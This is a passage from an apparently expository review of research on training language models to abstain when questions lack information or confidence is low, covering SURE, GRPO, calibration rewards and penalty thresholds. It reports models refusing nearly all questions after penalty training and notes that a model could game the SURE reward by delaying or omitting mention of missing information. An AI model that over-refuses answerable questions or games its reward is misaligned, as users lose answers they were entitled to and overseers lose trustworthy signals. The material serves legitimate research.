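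People recognised unanswerable questions better than chance, though they were more reliable on answerable ones. They spent about as long on both kinds. The estimated difference was 3%, but the 95% interval runs from 13% in one direction to 21% in the other, so a moderate difference is possible. Hard answerable maths problems took about 39% longer than unanswerable ones, while difficulty did not affect how long people spent on unanswerable problems, as we would expect if people stop working when they notice that information is missing.

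This is mostly a test of monitoring. People used the button to judge directly whether a question had an answer, after seeing an example of each kind. A test of control would have measured how often they declined to answer when asked for the answer itself.

### Reasoning on after finding the gap

The models had to write free responses, but their prompt warned that information might be missing and told them to stop reasoning immediately if it was. All seven reasoning models in the first comparison abstained less reliably than people. The models' reasoning traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably longer.

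Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the reasoning models also did much worse on unanswerable questions, relative to answerable ones, than six instruction-tuned counterparts. Reasoning training usually improves accuracy on answerable questions, which could explain part of that gap. However, four of the six instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering.

To find out when a model noticed the problem, the researchers split each trace into sentences and gave them one at a time to another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. It labelled a sentence "missing" only if the sentence stated that some input was absent, unknown or too ambiguous to use. General hesitation, such as "wait" or "maybe" alone, didn't count. One of the researchers labelled over 700 sentences by hand, and Qwen's balanced accuracy on them (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 0.87.

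On unanswerable questions, the first "missing" sentence came, on average, within roughly the first quarter of the trace. This is close to a direct measure of detection without action, because it shows where the problem first appears in the trace and how much the model writes afterwards, despite an instruction to stop. However, some of the later reasoning may be a sensible second look at the question, and the average includes traces that ended in abstention.

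Labelling errors could also make detection look earlier than it was. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary sentences. In a 100-sentence trace that never mentioned missing information, the chance of a false flag within the first 25 sentences would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, by Fan, Li and colleagues, had found a similar pattern in 2025 with a different judge. When they removed a necessary number from school maths problems, DeepSeek R1's average response grew from 1,226 tokens to 3,246, while GPT-4o wrote about 200 tokens either way. R1 questioned whether the problem could be solved in 95.5% of its traces, on average at the second of about 54 steps. It abstained on only 16.5% of the problems, so in at least 79% of cases it questioned the problem but didn't abstain.

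Long reasoning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's o1 also wrote more than twice as much when a number was missing, but it abstained on 55.7% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o. The 95.5% figure may also be too high, because Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge every step separately, which gives a long trace many chances to count as suspicious. Gu and colleagues had a judge assess each response as a whole and found that models recognized the problem in only about half of cases, though they tested other models and a wider mix of questions.

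Models can easily pick up the habit by imitation. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on just 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. The trained model wrote longer responses to school maths problems, especially those with missing information, and abstained less.

### Paying only for the right outcome

The simplest remedy is to include unanswerable problems in training and reward the model for declining them. Song and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model received a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

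Ordinary training without unanswerable problems lowered the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP, the set of school word problems, from 30% to 8%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the rate was 85%. On competition problems, the rate was 90%, compared with 2% after ordinary training. Adding the unanswerable problems lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on school maths and by 7 on a set of 40 competition problems.

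Some of that cost may follow from the reward. Let *u* be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and *p* the probability that the model would solve it if it were answerable. Abstaining earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*, so abstaining pays better when

*p* < *u* / (1 − *u*)

If *u* is 0.1, the model does better by abstaining whenever it would solve fewer than about 11% of such problems. It can therefore earn more by declining very hard problems, even when nothing suggests that information is missing.

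The trained model also refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions in SelfAware, up from 9%, although all its unanswerable training problems were mathematical. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their evaluation were mathematical, so the model might have refused answerable factual questions as well.

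Training on a larger share of unanswerable problems doesn't always improve a model. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 50% share raised the refusal rate to about 95% but lowered average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, barely learned to refuse until the share reached 30%.

A reward can also distinguish between good and bad ways of not answering. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues give 1.0 for asking about the missing fact, 0.6 for a formula that leaves it as a variable, and 0.3 for abstaining. An answer based on a stated assumption gets −0.3, and one based on a silently invented fact gets −1.0. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, Song's method produced more plain abstentions on unanswerable competition problems than the graded reward did (91% against 85%), but the model trained with the graded reward scored better on that reward's scale and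 lost less accuracy on school maths. Abstention appeared early in training, while asking and conditional answers developed more slowly, which suggests that the model could already abstain readily.

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six methods from 2025 and 2026 that train models to ask for information or decline to answer. All of them depend on tasks with an objective check, such as problems known to be missing a premise.

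### Comparing responses within a group

Tsvilodub and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works as follows.

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. A program or another model gives each response a reward, *r*.
3. The algorithm computes each response's advantage, *A* = (*r* − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation.
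4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

The algorithm also limits how far each update can move the model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in a response gets the same value. If a response correctly states that a length is missing but then invents one, training makes both the statement and the invention less likely. If other responses in the group make the same statement and then abstain, training on them makes the statement more likely. These effects partly cancel out, leaving whether the model stopped as the clearest difference to learn from.

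When all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Dividing by the standard deviation σ can also magnify small differences in reward. Suppose seven of eight responses are wrong and earn −0.1, while the eighth abstains and earns 0. The abstention's advantage is about 2.6, the same as if wrong answers earned −10. This helps explain why the search agents trained in *EchoSpec* (2026) were abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps, even though the penalty for wrong answers was only 0.1.

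Standard GRPO can also favour longer responses, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, which is another reason to reward brevity explicitly.

### A penalty for reasoning past the gap

The new reward is called SURE, for sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency. With the weights that Tsvilodub and colleagues chose, it is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × *e*

The outcome term, acc, is 1 for a correct answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term is the share of the trace that comes after the model first states that something is missing:

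*e* = (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of sentences in the trace and *k* is the position of the first "missing" sentence. The judge checks only the first 1,000 tokens, and *e* is 0 if it finds no such sentence there. The constant 0.5 keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model writes two traces for a problem that lacks a price. Both say so in the fourth sentence.

| Trace | *n* | *k* | *e* | Outcome | Reward |
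|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.6 | Abstains | 0.70 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 0.9 | Invents a price | 0.05 |

The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.325, so A has an advantage of +1 and B has −1. An outcome-only reward would produce the same advantages. But if B also abstained after its 40 sentences, both traces would earn 1 under the outcome-only reward, and the model would learn nothing from them. Under SURE, A would earn 0.70 and B would earn 0.55, so training would still favour stopping early.

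One weakness of the formula is that it rewards a guess more when the trace never mentions the missing price. Such a trace has an *e* of 0 and scores 0.5, far more than B's 0.05. Abstaining always scores above 0.5, so it remains the best choice, but if every response in a group is a guess, training favours those that don't mention the gap. The same term also penalizes a model for raising a possible gap in an answerable question, even if it checks and correctly rules the gap out.

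Tsvilodub and colleagues recognise that a model could raise its reward by waiting longer to mention that information is missing. In practice, *k* stayed about the same or fell while *n* shrank, which rules out a general delay. However, the model may have stopped mentioning the missing information altogether in some traces.

### Shorter traces and a mixed result on abstention

The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using questions from both benchmarks. For comparison, they also trained the same models with the outcome term alone and with the outcome term plus a penalty for every token beyond a minimum length. The table shows results averaged over the four models.

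| Training reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Outcome only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Outcome and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

SURE shortened traces by 44% overall and raised abstention by 14.7% on average. Across all three rewards, abstention rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points. If the 14.7% is also in percentage points, the two simpler rewards must have raised abstention by about 19 points on average, more than SURE did.

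The detailed results also favour the simpler rewards on abstention. On school maths problems with a quantity removed, outcome-only training produced more abstentions than SURE in three of the four models, though the two were almost equal in Qwen3-4B. On AbstentionBench, the results for the three smaller models look more like a tradeoff.

| Training reward | Abstention: subjective or false premise | Abstention: other | Accuracy: subjective or false premise | Accuracy: other |
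|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Outcome only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Outcome and length penalty | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |

The accuracy columns cover answerable questions from the same parts of the benchmark. SURE raised abstention less than the other rewards but did not reduce accuracy, so the rewards may differ partly in how readily they make a model abstain.

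One set of scores suggests a much larger drop in accuracy. On the school maths problems, early SURE checkpoints of the three smaller models answered 92% to 95% of the answerable questions correctly, while the final checkpoints answered only 72% to 76% correctly. A drop of about 20 points is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 3 points, so the two sets of scores may come from different questions.

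SURE's advantage over the plain length penalty is clearer. It reduced accuracy less, and the models could still reason at length when asked. A prompt that stressed the importance of the task lengthened the smaller models' traces on unanswerable questions by 354 tokens after SURE training, but by only 103 after training with the length penalty. People also took about 13% longer when a question was worth more points.

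### Better detection or a greater readiness to stop

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Thinking after SURE training with the method of Liu and colleagues, in which a probe triggers an instruction to abstain. On 1,000 held-out questions, abstention accuracy was 0.794 for the untrained model, 0.792 with the probe and 0.834 after SURE training. The probe system abstained on 33.3% of answerable questions, and the trained model on 18.4%.

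The trained model therefore distinguished the two kinds of question better than the probe system did. It is less clear whether it also did so better than the untrained model, because the 4-point gain could come from a lower threshold for abstaining, and the comparison doesn't include the untrained model's false abstentions. The probe probably failed to help partly because the prompt had already told the model to stop as soon as it found that information was missing.

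In the smaller models, the first "missing" sentence appeared at nearly the same point after training, but the text after it shrank, as expected if training mainly changed the decision to stop. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the sentence also came much earlier, so detection may have improved as well.

Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence on this because they measured recognition and abstention separately, before and after training. Their outcome-only training used GRPO with a penalty for abstaining on complete questions. Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, also makes the model write whether the question is answerable before it starts solving. If the model writes "unanswerable", it has to end its reasoning there. This table, calculated from their rates, shows the results per 100 questions with missing information.

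| Model and training | Never noted the gap | Noted it, answered anyway | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 54.7 | 26.7 | 18.6 |
| Outcome-only | 35.3 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3 | 0.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 47.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 |
| Outcome-only | 30.6 | 5.8 | 63.6 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 27.1 | 0.5 | 72.4 |

Outcome-only training reduced both kinds of failure. The number of gaps the models noted but ignored fell by 55% in the DeepSeek model and 82% in the Qwen3 model, while the number they never noted fell by about 35% in both. According to another figure in the study, the Qwen3 model's recognition after training was 77.8%, which would make its two reductions similar, at 55% and 53%. In relative terms, control apparently improved at least as much as monitoring.

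Some of the apparent improvement in monitoring may come from the model reporting more gaps without detecting more of them. A model that abstains normally says what is missing, so more abstentions mean more gaps noted in writing, even if the model had previously detected them without saying so. Probes fitted to the hidden states before and after training would help distinguish better detection from more reporting. If the probe's AUROC on the prompt alone stayed the same while abstention rose, training would mostly have changed what the model did with information it already had.

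Prompting the original models to check first for missing information produced almost the same results as outcome-only training. On questions with missing information, the DeepSeek model abstained 52.7% of the time in both cases, while the Qwen3 model abstained 65.8% of the time with the prompt and 63.6% after training. Both models could therefore already do much of what the reward trained them to do.

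Judge-Then-Solve nearly eliminated cases where a model noted missing information and answered anyway, partly because its required format allows no reasoning after a verdict of "unanswerable". It also lowered the share of complete questions answered correctly from 91.8% to 86.8% in the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% in the Qwen3 model. The Qwen3 model still failed to note the missing information in about 27% of incomplete questions, and a stronger incentive to stop after noting it would not help in those cases.

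## Rewarding honest confidence and penalising wrong answers

SURE and similar rewards need training questions already labelled as unanswerable. But most of the questions a model gets wrong do have answers, and they are not labelled to show which ones it should decline. Researchers have tried two kinds of reward for such questions. Rewarding the model for accurately stating how likely it is to be right greatly improves those estimates, but the model still answers everything. Deducting points for wrong answers does lead it to decline questions, sometimes nearly all of them.

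### Why an accuracy reward favours guessing

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date is right about once in 365 times, and an accuracy reward does not penalise the wrong guesses.

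Group-based training has the same bias. Suppose a model writes eight responses, four that abstain and four that guess. If every guess is wrong, all eight earn 0 and the model learns nothing. If one guess is right, the average reward is 1/8, so the lucky guess gets a positive advantage and the abstentions get a negative one. An abstention's advantage can therefore be negative but never positive, which fits the small fall in abstention after reinforcement learning in Tülu 3.

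Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". *Nature* published a later version of their argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### A reward that makes honesty the best policy

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

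*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A correct answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence earns −0.81. For a model with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so stating the true confidence gives the highest expected reward, *p*². If *p* is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, stating 0.9 gives 0.27, and claiming certainty gives 0.20. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

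However, the expected reward, *p*², is never negative. An abstention counts as a wrong answer, so it earns 0 if the model states a confidence of 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average by answering with a stated confidence of 10%. The reward therefore trains the model to report its confidence honestly but gives it no reason to withhold an answer.

In a small experiment by Damani and colleagues, a model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, or decline if it was very unsure. After RLCR training it kept predicting, with 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of only 0.02. When they replaced the squared error in the reward with a logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors much more heavily, the model declined almost every time. Under that reward, an answer with a 20% chance of being right scores about −0.30 on average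 even if the model reports its confidence accurately, so declining scores higher.

### Better numbers beside similar answers

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which each require facts from two paragraphs. They supplied both paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. They still counted only the original answer as correct, so the model gained nothing by pointing out that a paragraph was missing.

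The test questions came with both paragraphs. The table also shows averages over six datasets that the models hadn't trained on.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
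| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After the model was trained with the accuracy reward, its calibration error on HotpotQA equalled its error rate, which means that it reported near certainty almost every time. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error while lowering accuracy by about one point, so the main change was in the model's stated confidence.

On unfamiliar datasets, stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by 21 points on average. The gains also varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, a newer model, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and the AUROC was 0.58.

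The reward improved calibration more than written discussion of uncertainty did. Prompting the accuracy-trained model to discuss uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without that discussion.

A program can use a model's confidence scores to change the final answer. When the RLCR model answered each question several times, weighting the votes by confidence gave better results than a plain majority vote.

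Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 500 examples of careful self-analysis before training it with RLCR on maths. The extra step made its confidence better calibrated but lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it. The model's traces often reached the right answer, but it then put an apparently random number in the answer field, a failure at the last of the four links. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%.

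### A penalty that sets a threshold

Abstaining can score better than guessing only if wrong answers lose points. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). With a gain *g* of 1 and a penalty *c* of *t*/(1 − *t*), Koriat and Goldsmith's threshold, *c*/(*g* + *c*), equals *t*. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when *p*, the probability of being correct, is greater than *t*.

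| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Expected reward, *p* = 0.7 | Expected reward, *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

Kalai and colleagues intend this as a way to score tests, with the threshold stated in each question. They didn't train a model on it. Experiments by Moon and by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that many models would follow such an instruction poorly without training.

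Researchers who train with penalties usually fix the penalty in advance. Pan and colleagues point out that the common scheme of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer sets the same threshold for every question: a 50% chance of being correct. In their method, the reward for abstaining depends on how often the model's other attempts at the question succeed. It is 1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. The break-even point is still 50%, where answering and abstaining both earn 0 on average, but the model has a stronger incentive to abstain on questions that are clearly too hard and to answer those that are clearly easy.

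Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalising errors, because only the differences between the rewards matter. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.3, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct is above 0.3. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), raising the reward for abstaining turned more of a small model's wrong answers on maths problems into abstentions, but it was difficult to set the reward without also losing too many correct answers.

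### Models that stopped answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that penalising wrong answers can make a model refuse nearly every question, not just those where its confidence is below the threshold. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused.

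In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 new questions from the easy group fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When Che and colleagues made the model answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, and the model has a 95% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Answering an easy question earns 0.75 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.5. The best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But if training mainly changes how readily the model answers questions in general, the model will answer fewer of both kinds, because the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones.

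It then has trouble recovering. If the model answers with probability *a*, the strength of the push on its readiness to answer is proportional to

*a*(1 − *a*)

This is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 but only about 0.008 when *a* is 0.008, because a model that rarely answers has few chances to be rewarded for answering. Developers often add a term that penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, but Che and colleagues prove that the term's pull back towards that point shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero as the wrong answers disappear, so the model appears to be improving on the training curve.

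A control run supports this account. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, the median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability collapsed by the tenth step, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered for most questions.

The standard version of GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If only one response in a group gives an answer, a right answer gains exactly as much as a wrong one loses, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, training encourages them whenever *p* is above 0.5, even if the penalty was meant to set the threshold at 0.9.

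These models gave short answers and had to decide at the first token whether to answer or refuse. A reasoning model could work on the problem before deciding, which might help it separate easy questions from hard ones. The collapse may therefore be less severe in reasoning models.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar collapse on school maths problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct initially got 70.1% of its answers right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but at about 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems in both runs. Answering at that penalty requires 90% confidence, which the model could probably have had on many of the easier problems.

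Bottman and Oblomkov describe training as a race between two changes. The penalty makes the model answer less often, but practice makes its answers more accurate. If accuracy rises fast enough, the model keeps answering. This probably explains why it kept answering despite a penalty slightly above the break-even point.

They also checked what such a collapse does to the internal signal, using a logic task in which the model judges whether a statement follows from a set of rules. The model received a fixed reward for claiming without proof that the statement follows, and a larger one for showing correctly that it doesn't. When the fixed reward was too high, the models claimed that most statements followed, including those that didn't. A linear probe fitted before training still separated the two kinds of statement in ten collapsed models, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99, so most of the information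 behind the answers was still there. But the probe's scores had shifted, and at its original cutoff it misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that don't follow.

A model can also abstain too often because its training doesn't penalise refusals. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains models on both answerable and unanswerable questions, removing the penalty for refusing an answerable question substantially raised false refusals and sharply lowered accuracy. A penalty of 1 worked better than one of 0.5.

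### Moving the threshold out of training

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and learn a confidence for each answer. When people use the model, a program withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Their reward resembles RLCR's but counts correctness twice as heavily. With RLCR's weights, the expected reward *p*² is almost flat near zero, so a model gains very little by improving on problems it almost never solves. Doubling the weight of correctness adds *p* to the expected reward, so it is no longer flat near zero.

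In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions answered after applying the threshold from 47% to about 80%, and raised accuracy from 43% to 69%. In the larger model, the share reached 98% and accuracy reached 94%. A linear probe supplied the confidence in these tests, so it is unclear whether confidence stated in words would work as well. The model still answers every question, and the program decides when to abstain.

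### Confidence that doesn't transfer to a new format

An outside threshold is useful only if the confidence remains informative on new kinds of question. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the answers agreed. They converted this agreement into a confidence that matched how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that confidence in a single reply.

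The model also learned to give its own most common answer, right or wrong, so the training could not directly make its answers more accurate. Accuracy hardly changed, but GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error on new questions from the training subjects fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17. On school maths, the calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The gains were smaller on medical and legal questions and on common misconceptions, none of which were in the training data.

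Steyvers and colleagues also showed the models two questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on single confidence ratings didn't reliably improve these comparisons, and training on comparisons didn't reliably improve the ratings. Training on both tasks together produced broader gains.

A model with a better general sense of what it knows should have done better on both tasks. The models may instead have learned to turn an internal signal into one kind of output. Choosing whether to answer is another kind, so a model that has learned to state good confidence ratings may not be any better at abstaining, though Steyvers and colleagues didn't test this.

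### Rewarding a model for judging its own honesty

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, add a second layer of self-assessment. The model gives each sentence of its response a confidence score. The training program compares these scores with the model's internal confidence, which it estimates from agreement among repeated samples. The share of sentences whose scores are close enough is *F*. The model also predicts this share, and the accuracy of its prediction *F̂* is

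*Z* = 1 − (*F̂* − *F*)²

If a response is more faithful than the average of its group, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose two responses both have an *F* of 0.8 and a faithfulness advantage of 0.20. If the model predicts 0.8 for the first, *Z* is 1 and the advantage doubles to 0.40. If it predicts 0.2 for the second, *Z* is 0.64 and the advantage becomes 0.33. Training therefore favours the response that the model judged correctly.

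The models trained on 2,000 factual questions, and the researchers tested them on ten datasets. The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
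| With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% |

The study reports improvements over standard reinforcement learning of up to 63% in Qwen and about 9% in Llama. In Qwen, standard training worked well on the training task but transferred badly to others. Accuracy was almost the same with and without the feedback, so the feedback mainly changed the confidence scores.

A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the response with hedges, such as "probably", that match the scores. The trained model doesn't add the hedges itself, and neither model learns to withhold anything. The training goal also doesn't penalise consistent errors, because reporting 100% confidence counts as faithful when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.
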